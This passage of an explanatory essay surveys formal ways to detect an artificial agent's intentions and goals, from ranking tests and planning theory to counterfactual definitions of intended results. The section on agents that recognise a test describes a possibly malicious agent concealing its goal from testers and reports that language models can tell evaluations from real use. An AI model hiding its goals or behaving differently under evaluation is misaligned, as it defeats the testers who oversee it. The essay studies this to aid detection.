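The program's own estimate gives the right answer, but it does not fit neatly into the expected-utility formula. The delivery robot had a false belief about the vase, whereas the chess program has correct information about the position and the rules and is uncertain only about what follows from them. In this case, it follows that the capture loses. Standard expected utility assumes that the agent has worked out all such consequences, so we have to treat the program's score as its best guess at the value of a move. We must also use the score it acted on, since an earlier, shallower search may have favoured another move.

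A tolerance is useful when an agent does not try to find the best option. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose a developer makes the chess program less predictable by letting it choose at random among moves within 0.3 pawns of the best. If it castles, it does so on purpose, even though the capture scored higher. We can allow for this by changing the "≥ 0" in the formula to "≥ −0.3".

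A tolerance can also hide faults. With a penalty of 2 for breaking the vase, the delivery robot scored the short path at 8.4 and the long path at 8. A tolerance of 0.5 would count both as intended, so the test would miss a motor fault that sent the robot the long way. No single tolerance is correct for every agent, either. If we double all of an agent's utilities, its choices stay the same, but the gaps between its options' utilities double. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani makes the related point about thresholds that a difference of some number of points in desirability means nothing without a scale, just like a difference of some number of degrees in temperature.

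Satisficers often do choose the best option once we count the time spent thinking, since a move that is 0.1 pawns better may not be worth another minute of search. But working out whether more thought is worthwhile also takes thought, so at some point the agent must stop without calculating that it should. The ranking test works better if it uses the agent's own estimate and adds a tolerance only when the agent's decision rule contains one. The chess program is then not a counterexample to the test, although an investigator who does not know the program's rule will have to guess the tolerance.

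### Plans that settle a question

Bratman's planning theory raises a more serious problem. He argues that an intention settles a question, while even a very strong desire may not. Someone who has decided to see a musical in New York stops asking where to spend the weekend and starts asking which train to catch. She tends to keep her intention without reconsidering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this helps people make decisions before they are rushed or tempted, complete long projects, and coordinate with others.

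In Cariani's example, a traveller has bought train tickets and booked a hotel when one of her favourite artists announces a concert near home. Suppose she would rank the concert first if she reconsidered, even after counting the money she would lose. If she boards the train without reconsidering, she still does so intentionally.

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack designed an artificial planner that could behave like this. A filter discarded options incompatible with its current plans, but an override could let a promising one through. Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the design in Tileworld, a grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Cariani explains that their override let the agent consider a new hole only if it was worth more than the current one by some margin.

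Suppose the margin is 3, and the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 when one worth 7 appears at the same distance. The difference is only 2, so the filter discards the new hole and the agent carries on, although it would have ranked the new hole first if it had compared the two. The agent is following its design and its plan, so calling this a malfunction would be misleading.

A defender could list only the options that the agent's decision process compared, which was the best way to deal with manoeuvres that the delivery robot never considered. But a planner's filter may discard every alternative to the plan, leaving the planned action as the only option on the list. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second condition would then count that action as unintended, because it requires the agent to have at least two options.

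Another defence adds a bonus to the utility of whatever the agent has already decided to do. Bratman rejected the idea that an intention is simply one more reason to act. If it were, deciding to do something foolish could add enough reason to make it sensible. A large enough bonus would reproduce the traveller's behaviour, but we would be adjusting her utilities to fit what she did.

We could instead rank policies, meaning rules for acting in each situation. Cariani describes simulations in which David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every step with agents that reconsidered only after they had finished. The agents that waited did better when the environment changed slowly, because they spent no time deliberating along the way, and the others did better when it changed very fast. So never reconsidering before finishing can be the best policy available. But an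 action can follow from the best policy without being the best action, so defending the test this way changes what it measures.

The most promising defence is to use the ranking from when the agent last deliberated. The traveller ranked New York first when she made her plan and is still carrying it out, so this defence correctly counts boarding the train as intended. But it abandons the original test, which required an action to be the agent's best option at the time of acting. Investigators must also check whether the plan was still in force. If the traveller had cancelled the trip and then absent-mindedly boarded the same train, her old ranking would be irrelevant.

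### When an agent should reconsider

If carrying on with a plan can be intentional, investigators need to know when an agent was supposed to stop and think again. Cariani argues that comparing the overall desirability of a new option with that of the current plan is too expensive, since this is nearly what deliberation itself involves. He proposes comparing only features that the agent can assess at little or no cost. An agent should reconsider if, for any such feature i,

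d_i(new option) − d_i(current plan) > τ_i

Here d_i is how well an option does on feature i, and τ_i is the threshold for that feature. In Tileworld, the features might be how many points a hole is worth and how close it is. A new hole worth only slightly more might still make the agent reconsider because it is much closer.

Cariani says that his proposal still needs testing in simulations. If engineers built an agent this way, its records could help them tell whether it was persisting as designed or malfunctioning when it ignored a better option. The agent followed its design if the option crossed none of the thresholds. If the option crossed one and the agent still did not reconsider, the override failed.

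### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define intention in terms of commitment. Roughly, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something it believes is not yet true to become true, and will keep that goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of first believing that it is about to do the action and then doing it. The belief requirement excludes the case of the nephew who runs over his uncle without knowing who he is hitting.

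This definition does not mention the best option, so it allows the traveller to intend her trip despite the concert. But commitment until success or impossibility is very strong. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls it fanatical and distinguishes it from Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment, which an agent can also drop if its reason for the goal no longer holds. The traveller could then cancel her trip if the theatre cancelled the musical.

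Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, point out that an agent must commit to a time as well as a goal. They imagine a household robot, Bobby, that is asked to cook dinner. Bobby puts off buying the food until the last moment, is delayed by an open bridge and reaches the shop after it has closed. Bobby never gives up its goal, but the dinner fails because of its scheduling. Van Zee and colleagues therefore represent an intention as an action paired with a time, and require the agent to believe that all its intended actions are jointly possible.

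Investigators who cannot see an agent's plans can look for persistence. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an agent shows commitment if its "intention quotient" score stays high from some point onward, and falls substantially only when the agent believes it has achieved the goal or can no longer do so. Investigators cannot establish this from one action. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) allows for dormant intentions, which remain among an agent's commitments without currently affecting what it does, so a ranking of its present options might reveal nothing about them.

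### Measuring intention by five features

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, propose detecting intentional action without first identifying a goal, a ranking or a plan. They look for five patterns in the record of what an agent observes and does:

- **Conflict** is how unpredictable the next action remains once we know the agent's surroundings. They measure it in bits, using Shannon entropy.
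- **Control** is how far the agent acts despite cues that made its action less likely.
- **Memory** is how much its past actions help us to predict the next one.
- **Endogeny** requires that no single event in the surroundings be enough to predict the next action.
- **Complexity** is how much better we can predict the action from several events together than from the events taken separately.

Their example of control is someone who notices a $20 bill on the way to work. Suppose she walks on 90% of the time in general, but only 45% of the time when there is money on the ground. If she walks on anyway, the score for that cue is log₂(0.45/0.90) = −1, which adds one bit to the measure of control. An example of complexity is an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two sensors is active. If each sensor is active half the time, independently of the other, neither sensor alone helps predict the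 alarm, but the two together determine it.

None of the five features is sufficient alone. Pandžić and colleagues give the example of an agent that throws a die to select its action. With six equally likely actions, the conflict score is about 2.6 bits, but the agent need not have intended the particular action it took. Learning programs that sometimes try options at random would raise the same difficulty. Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal, but they predict these scores for four kinds of agent in simple tasks:

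| Feature | Random agent | Reflex agent | Agent that learns which actions pay, without a model of the world | Agent that plans with a model of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

The endogeny score predicted for the random agent does not obviously follow from the measure. No event helps predict what a random agent will do, so the agent fully meets the stated condition. The formula needs something more to distinguish independence from randomness.

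The conflict measure is also hard to reconcile with the ranking test. If the delivery robot always takes the short path in the same surroundings, its action is completely predictable and its conflict score is zero. Yet consistently preferring the short path is good evidence that the robot takes it on purpose. Pandžić and colleagues treat intention as a matter of degree and combine all five scores, so a low conflict score need not be decisive. Still, an agent with a clear favourite will score lower for conflict than one without.

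Their proposal also needs a long record of behaviour from an agent whose habits stay stable. It may help investigators decide whether an agent generally acts like a planner, but it is less suited to deciding whether the agent deleted a particular file intentionally. Control is the only feature they measure for a particular event, and measuring it still requires knowing how the agent usually behaves.

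### Planning and moral status

Some philosophers think that certain kinds of agency could give an AI system moral status, meaning that its interests would matter for their own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) discusses this view alongside the more familiar one that consciousness matters. One kind of agency it covers is setting and pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A system that ranks its options afresh at every step may have no intentions in Bratman's sense, because it never settles in advance what it will do. But philosophers who think that intentions consist of beliefs and desires could say that such a system has everything this kind of agency requires, if its estimates and scores really are beliefs and desires. That is doubtful for a chess program, which suggests that ranking alone is not enough for moral status. A filter like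 the one in Tileworld would make the program more of a planner, but it is hard to see why that alone would give it moral status. Those who think that only beings capable of feeling have moral status would deny it to both systems, however well they planned.

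## Asking an agent for its second and third choices

The best-option test uses only the option an agent took, and we can't apply it without knowing the agent's utilities. In July 2018, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed the Intentional Agency Experiment, which uses more of the agent's choices and doesn't require knowing its utilities. The tester supposes that the agent has a certain goal, sees what it does, tells it that this won't work, and sees what it does instead. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the proposal among 28 posts that participants in an AI safety summer programme wrote in a single day.

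### How the experiment works

1. The tester builds a causal model of the situation, lists the agent's possible actions and supposes a goal G, such as a particular variable having the value 10.
2. The tester ranks the actions by P(G | do(a)), which is the probability that G comes about if the agent does a.
3. The agent chooses an action. If it isn't the one at the top of the ranking, the experiment ends and the tester concludes that the agent does not have the goal.
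4. If it is the top action, the tester tells the agent that this action has no chance of bringing about G, and lets it choose again. The tester compares the new choice with the next action in the ranking, and continues down the list.

The more rounds an agent passes, the more intention the tester ascribes to it. Gietelink Oldenziel imagined a scale with rocks at the bottom because they have no possible actions. An ant might pass some rounds, and humans would rank higher.

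### A robot with four options

Suppose the delivery robot took the short path and broke the vase, and the owner suspects the breakage was intentional. The tester lists four options and estimates how likely each is to deliver the parcel and how likely it is to break the vase.

| Option | Chance of delivering the parcel | Chance of breaking the vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the short path | 95% | 30% |
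| Take the long path | 90% | 0% |
| Ask a resident to carry the parcel | 70% | 5% |
| Slide the parcel across the floor | 50% | 20% |

The short path is the best way both to deliver the parcel and to break the vase, so we can't tell from the robot's original choice which it wanted to do. The tester first supposes that it wanted to break the vase, and tells it that the short path won't do so. A robot with that goal would now slide the parcel across the floor. This robot takes the short path again, so it fails the second round of the test for that goal.

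The tester then supposes that the robot wanted to deliver the parcel. When the robot learns that the short path won't work, it takes the long path. When it learns that the long path won't work either, it asks a resident, and after that it slides the parcel, passing every round.

A robot could also follow the whole order by luck. If it chooses at random among the options that the tester hasn't yet excluded, it has a 1/4 chance of choosing the top option, then a 1/3 chance of choosing the second, then a 1/2 chance of choosing the third, which leaves only the last. The probability of all this happening is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24.

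The table shows how much the tester learns from each round. At the start, the tester assumes that the robot either chooses at random or wants to deliver the parcel and never makes a mistake, and considers the two equally likely.

| Rounds passed | Chance that a random robot gets this far | Probability that the robot wants to deliver the parcel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/12 | 92% |
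| 3 | 1/24 | 96% |
| 4 | 1/24 | 96% |

A robot's first choice is already some evidence of intent, and its second and third choices add to it. If there are four options, the fourth choice adds nothing, because only one option is left. With ten options, a robot choosing at random would match the whole predicted order about once in 3.6 million attempts.

The number of rounds an agent passes is a poor measure of intention, though, because the chance of passing by luck depends on the number of options. A random agent has a 1/12 chance of passing two rounds with four options, but a 1/90 chance with ten. These figures also indicate how confident the tester should be that the agent has the goal, not how strongly it wants the goal. A robot that would abandon the parcel as soon as it rained could still pass every round indoors.

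### The tester's ranking and the agent's ranking

The best-option test ranks actions by the agent's own utilities and beliefs, while the tester in Gietelink Oldenziel's experiment ranks them only by how likely each is to bring about G. The two rankings agree if the agent shares the tester's beliefs, values G at 1 and values everything else at 0, because an action's expected utility is then the probability that it brings about G.

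Few agents care about only one thing. A robot that loses 20 for breaking the vase would choose the long path first. The tester would conclude that delivering parcels isn't the robot's goal, although it earns 10 for each delivery. The tester could instead suppose that the robot's goal is to deliver the parcel without breaking the vase. The long path does this 90% of the time and the short path about 67%, if delivery and breakage are independent, so the robot would now pass the first round. But the tester would have to guess what else the robot cares about.

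An agent's false beliefs cause a similar problem. If the robot wrongly thinks the long path is flooded, its second choice will be to ask a resident, and it will fail the test for a goal even though it has that goal. The tester can reduce this risk by telling the robot the probabilities before the first round.

### From having a goal to acting on purpose

If the robot passed every round, we would learn what it tends to pursue, but the owner wanted to know about one turn on one afternoon. Davidson's climber would have passed a test for wanting to be rid of his partner, but he let go of the rope by accident. To conclude that the robot turned onto the short path on purpose, we must also assume that it had the same goal that afternoon and that the goal led to the turn in the right way, without a motor fault or controller reset intervening.

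Knowing the goal still helps, because we can then predict what the robot would do on purpose, and a random fault seldom produces the same movement.

Failing a test tells us less about the action. The robot failed the test for wanting to break the vase, but it may well have taken the short path on purpose, to deliver the parcel.

### A rock in a bowl

In a comment on the post, Vaniver asked how the experiment would distinguish an ant from a rock in a bowl. Wherever we release the rock, it moves as though it wants to follow a path to the bottom. The experiment seems to exclude the rock only because the tester lists no actions for it, and the procedure doesn't show which actions are available. We can't tell from watching a rock roll whether it could have floated but decided to roll. Vaniver suggested that in practice we settle this by looking at how things are built, since a rock has no parts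 that would let it float.

Gietelink Oldenziel replied that actions exist only within a simplified model of the world. In a full deterministic description, a human has no alternatives either. On his view, something has actions if we can give it a hypothetical situation and get back what it would do. A rock balanced on a mountain peak might fall either way, but it doesn't choose which.

With this reply, as with the best-option test, someone must still decide what goes on the list. Blocking the route doesn't remove this problem. It does separate a rock from an ant: if we put a wall across the bowl, the rock comes to rest against it, while the ant looks for a way round. But a stream blocked by a log will also take another way down, and then another if we block that. If the tester lists the stream's possible channels as actions, it could pass several rounds for the goal of reaching the sea. We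 still need a reason to say that a goal is a poor explanation of what the stream does.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, provide a statistical way to compare the two explanations. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They describe a device by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an agent by the goal that it pursues. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely,

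P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow. The general version of the theory gives simpler goals and rules more weight.

A falling rock is better described by physics than by a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we say the rock wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. Similarly, the rule "water flows to the lowest point beside it" predicts each detour a stream takes. They regard a thermostat as a borderline case, since "start heating when the temperature is too low" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that picks moves for the Go program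 AlphaGo is at the other extreme, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

The test used a simulated triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each of which was a possible goal. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Both kinds of system could make occasional mistakes. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit.

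| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
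| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 92% |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 between the unrounded scores makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The system that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the method allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise its agent score would have been 92.1, and the device explanation would have won. For a triangle that followed the walls, the comparison favoured a device that turns whenever it meets a wall, although the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

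One weakness is that the method has to divide all the probability between the two explanations even when neither fits well, as with the random triangle. The results also depend on the list of goals. A triangle that went straight to an empty corner might look like a device because none of the four goals was there.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two further criticisms. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as turning left or right once, citing a goal can't make its behaviour much simpler to describe. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it could count a lucky fit as agency. For example, a rock of exactly the right size might block a pipe as well as anything could.

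"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it should start going left. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change its behaviour if the pipe were wider.

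Each later round of Gietelink Oldenziel's experiment changes what an action would achieve, so it tests for this kind of adaptation in a way that a single record of behaviour can't. But some systems can't adapt by themselves. If we replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would go on switching it on in cold weather. Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat is an agent only if we include its designers, who would have built it differently for a cooler. They treat most reinforcement-learning systems the same way, because a policy usually stops changing when training ends. Such a policy could still pass the later rounds if it had learned in training to respond to signs that a route was closed.

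### When an agent can't consider hypotheticals

We can't tell an ant that a plan will fail, as we could a person. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested approximating the experiment by blocking the ant's route to some sugar and seeing whether it finds a way round. If the ant climbs over the obstacle, he would conclude that the obstacle had failed to rule out the ant's first choice, not that the ant had moved on to its second.

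Even an agent that understands the question may infer too much from it. If the robot learns that the short path won't work, it may suspect a power cut and decide that the long path won't work either. The tester wants the robot to imagine taking the short path as usual, only for something to stop the delivery at the last moment, with everything else unchanged. Gietelink Oldenziel admitted that clean hypotheticals like this are impossible to arrange in practice. The tester may have to recalculate the ranking after each round to allow for what the agent has probably inferred.

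An agent may also fail because it can't work out an alternative. The language-model agents in *PlanBench-XL* (2026) completed fewer tasks as more routes through their tools were blocked, and had particular trouble when a tool failed silently. Testers should check that an agent can find the second-best option before concluding that it doesn't want the goal.

A theorem in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suggests a way to see an agent's later choices without asking for them. It concerns agents that need to succeed only once and can't see whether they have. If such an agent acts optimally, we can describe it as updating its beliefs as though all its earlier attempts had failed, because nothing it does now would matter if one had succeeded. Suppose a robot must warn its owner about a fire but can't tell whether a warning has arrived. It might send a text,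 then telephone, then sound an alarm, which would show a tester three of its choices in order.

### Goals that produce the same order

Suppose customers sign for 80% of the parcels that reach them, however the parcels arrive. A robot that wants a signature would then rank the four options the same way as a robot that wants to deliver the parcel. The experiment can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different rankings.

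Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this problem is general. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. To find out, we could swap the cheese for another food, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. But an investigator doesn't need to settle every distinction. The owner of the vase doesn't need to know whether the robot wanted a delivery or a signature, because neither goal would have given it a reason to break the vase.

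McGregor and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. We can always say that the system believes it will fail forever unless it acts exactly as it does. They doubt that such explanations would often be useful, but their framework doesn't yet include a way to judge which explanations are better.

The experiment gives some protection against far-fetched goals because the tester names the goal before the agent chooses. This protection weakens if the tester keeps trying new goals until one fits. If six goals each put the four options in a different order, a robot that ranks the options at random has a 6/24 chance of matching one of them. Testers should therefore say in advance which goals they will consider, and count all of them when they report a match.

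### A fixed list that happens to match

A programmer could give a robot the whole order as a list: short path, long path, resident, floor. The robot would then pass every round without working out which options would deliver the parcel.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program adapts, while the second keeps following its table and loses to almost anyone.

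We can test the robot in the same way by moving the recipient to a room at the end of the long path. The long path should now rank first, followed by the resident, the floor, and the short path. A robot that still gives its old ranking fails. A robot that ranks the four options at random would pass both tests with probability 1/24 × 1/24 = 1/576.

A programmer could add a second list for the new room and a third for the next one. No finite number of tests rules this out, but the lists get longer with each test, while "it wants to deliver the parcel" stays the same length. The comparison between agents and devices therefore increasingly favours explaining the behaviour by a goal. If we do find a list, somebody probably wrote it to get parcels delivered, so the goal may belong to the programmer.

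### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents misjudge probabilities and run out of time. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested continuing the experiment if an agent's choice is close to the best, and accounting for how long it had to think. As with the chess program, the tester would have to guess how large a tolerance to allow.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a model in which an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more it would cost. For a single decision, the probability of choosing action a is proportional to

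exp(β × EU(a))

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. Suppose the robot values a delivery at 1 and everything else at 0, and its β is 10. It first tries the short path 59% of the time, the long path 36%, asking a resident 5%, and sliding the parcel less than 1%. Trying the long path first is an ordinary mistake, but sliding the parcel first is strong evidence that the robot values something else.

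This robot follows the whole order 45% of the time, about eleven times the 1/24 expected from a random robot. A tester who stopped at the first mistake would still usually conclude that it doesn't want to deliver parcels, so it is better to compare how well the two explanations predict all of its choices than to require a perfect match.

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness in roughly this way, by how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than random choice does. In their example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it. It scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, if it always does. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options. If we treat our robot's choices among four, three and then two options as separate decisions, the maximum is ln 4 + ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 24, or about 3.2, compared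 with 1.4 for its first choice alone.

Their measure gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always goes to it, because the cheese's location predicts both behaviours equally well. Gietelink Oldenziel's experiment would exclude the avoiding mouse in the first round. An investigator should want to know about that mouse, since consistently choosing the worst option is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently choosing the best.

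Mistakes can also be systematic in ways this model doesn't capture. A weak chess player may misjudge the same kind of position every time. The language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reliably reached its goals in a grid, but keys it had no use for still influenced its route.

### Agents that recognise a test

Gietelink Oldenziel conceded that the model fails if the agent knows about the test and tries to deceive the tester. This is a serious limitation, because he introduced the experiment to discern the intentions of a highly intelligent and possibly malicious agent that wants to hide them.

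An agent can easily hide a goal from this test. Suppose a robot wants to break the vase. When the tester says that the short path won't break it, the robot only has to take the short path again, as a robot without that goal would. Switching paths is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent has a goal it would want to hide, but staying on the short path is poor evidence that it doesn't.

Current language models can often recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models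 raise the question unprompted, or behave differently when they recognise a test.

An agent can probably tell it is being tested if someone repeatedly says its latest choice will fail. Ordinary failures, such as closed roads, command errors and colleagues who don't reply, are less suspicious, and the agent's logs will often show what it tried next. Investigators can rank the options the agent had each time and compare its second and third choices with that ranking, although they can't choose which options fail.

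## Which results of an action were intended

We may know that a robot took the short path on purpose without knowing whether it did so to break the vase. Most actions have several results, and agents act for the sake of only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car, and it does. Bob intends to get the money, but destroying the car is a side effect.

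The formal accounts of intended results share one idea. Suppose a result was going to happen whatever the agent did. If another option would then have been at least as good for the agent as the one it took, the agent intended the result.

Suppose the insurance pays 50 and losing the garage costs Bob 20. Burning it is worth 30 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 50, so he would have no reason to burn it. He therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he would still light the fire.

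We guarantee a result in this sense by setting one variable in the causal model and letting the model determine the rest. For example, we can give Bob the insurance money while his garage is still standing, even though no insurer would pay in that case. Bob's knowledge that the car would burn doesn't affect the test. The law sometimes uses a different notion of intent, which counts near-certain side effects as intended.

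### The variables an agent meant to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intended results in two steps. They first ask which variables the agent meant to affect, such as whether the vase breaks, and then which values it wanted those variables to have. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published an earlier version in 2015 based on influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, its utilities and chance events. Both versions give the same answers in the standard examples. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, extended both to cover foreseen side effects.

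For the first step, which is Definition 4.4 in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, we need a reference set. This is a list of alternatives with which we compare the action a that the agent performed. By doing a, the agent intended to affect the variables in O if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ fixed) for at least one alternative a′ in the reference set.
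2. No smaller set taken from O′ meets condition 1.

"With O′ fixed" means that every variable in O′ has the value it would have had if the agent had done a, even though the agent does a′ instead.

In the delivery robot example, a delivery earns the robot 10, minus 1 for time on the short path or 2 on the long one, and the short path has a 0.3 chance of breaking the vase. The long path is the only alternative in the reference set. If we hold the vase's outcome fixed at what it would have been on the short path, the vase has a 0.3 chance of breaking even when the robot takes the long path.

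| What we fix | Long path, if the vase is worth nothing | Long path, if breaking the vase earns 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |
| The vase | 8 | 8.9 |
| The journey time | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 9.9 |

If the vase is worth nothing, the short path scores 9. The long path also scores 9 once we fix the journey time, so the robot intended to affect the time. Fixing both the time and the vase still gives 9, but the vase adds nothing, so condition 2 excludes it.

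If breaking the vase earns 3, the short path scores 10 − 1 + 0.9 = 9.9. Fixing either the vase's state or the time alone does not make the long path as good as the short one, but fixing both does, so the robot intended to affect both.

### Why the set has to be large enough but no larger

A simpler definition would guarantee only one result at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject it because of cases like the robot that earns 3 for breaking the vase. In their own example, Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Suppose Louis gains 50 from each death and is sure he won't go to jail. Planting the bomb is then worth 100. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. He would also plant it if only Sibella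 were going to die anyway. The simpler definition would therefore imply that he intended neither death. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths are guaranteed, which is why their definition allows O to be part of a larger set.

If the set could include more results than necessary, though, side effects would count as intended. Suppose instead that Louis gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. Guaranteeing both deaths would again remove his reason to plant the bomb, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's alone. Condition 2 therefore excludes Sibella's death from the intended results.

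There can be more than one smallest set. Ward and colleagues describe Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction. None of these benefits would be enough on its own to make her give. Suppose each is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so giving is worth 3 overall. If she were going to get any two of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would keep it. Each pair is therefore a smallest set, and she intended all three benefits because each is in at least one pair. The donation also gets her the charity's newsletter, but she did not intend that because it is not in any smallest set.

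Searching for these sets can take a long time. A model with three result variables has seven sets to check, and one with 20 has more than a million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method. They hope that in practice only a few results matter to an agent. If no set needs more than k variables, the search time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

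### The value the agent wanted

Knowing which variables an agent meant to affect is not enough to determine which results it intended. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

The second step, Definition 4.8, deals with this. An agent intends to bring about a particular value o of O if:

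1. It intended to affect O.
2. It thought that its action might lead to o.
3. None of the other values that it thought might result has a higher expected utility.

The doctor intended the patient to survive, since survival was possible and better than death. The robot that earns 3 for breaking the vase intended to break it, even if the vase survives. When a broken vase lowers the score by 20, the robot takes the long path, which scores 8. The short path would score 9 if we guaranteed that the vase would survive, so the robot takes the long path to keep the vase whole.

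Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" can be the wrong word when success is unlikely. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5 million, but it would be odd to say she intends to. They suggest that a person's hopes might include every reasonably good result, not only the best. The ticket buyer would be happy with any prize above $10,000, for example.

### The alternatives in the reference set

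For the robot, we considered only the long path as an alternative. The 2015 version compared an action with every alternative, which may seem fairer, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a case where this gives the wrong answer.

Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school or clinic he supports at 1. He can choose a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each costs 1 to run. He picks the first, which is worth 8 after its cost.

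| What we fix | Second programme | Doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If both alternatives are in the reference set, fixing the schools is enough, because the second programme would then be worth 9. Fixing the clinics is not enough with either alternative. Daniel therefore intended to support schools but not clinics, although he cares about them equally. If doing nothing is the only alternative in the reference set, we have to fix both the schools and the clinics, so he intended to support both.

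Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a default, such as doing nothing, and adding other alternatives when they seem relevant. In one of their examples, a man can save George, or he can save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10, his shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of saving anyone at −1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we find that he intended to save George, but not that he also intended to protect his shoes. To find that, we have to include the option of saving Tom and Jim, which society would regard as the moral one.

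The modeller's choice of alternatives can change which results count as intended, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. But many of the resulting answers conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Daniel supported the first programme *rather than doing nothing* for the sake of both schools and clinics. He supported it *rather than the second programme* for the sake of the schools, since the second would have supported more clinics. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intended to earn the money if we compare his choice with not working, but not if we compare it with taking the other job.

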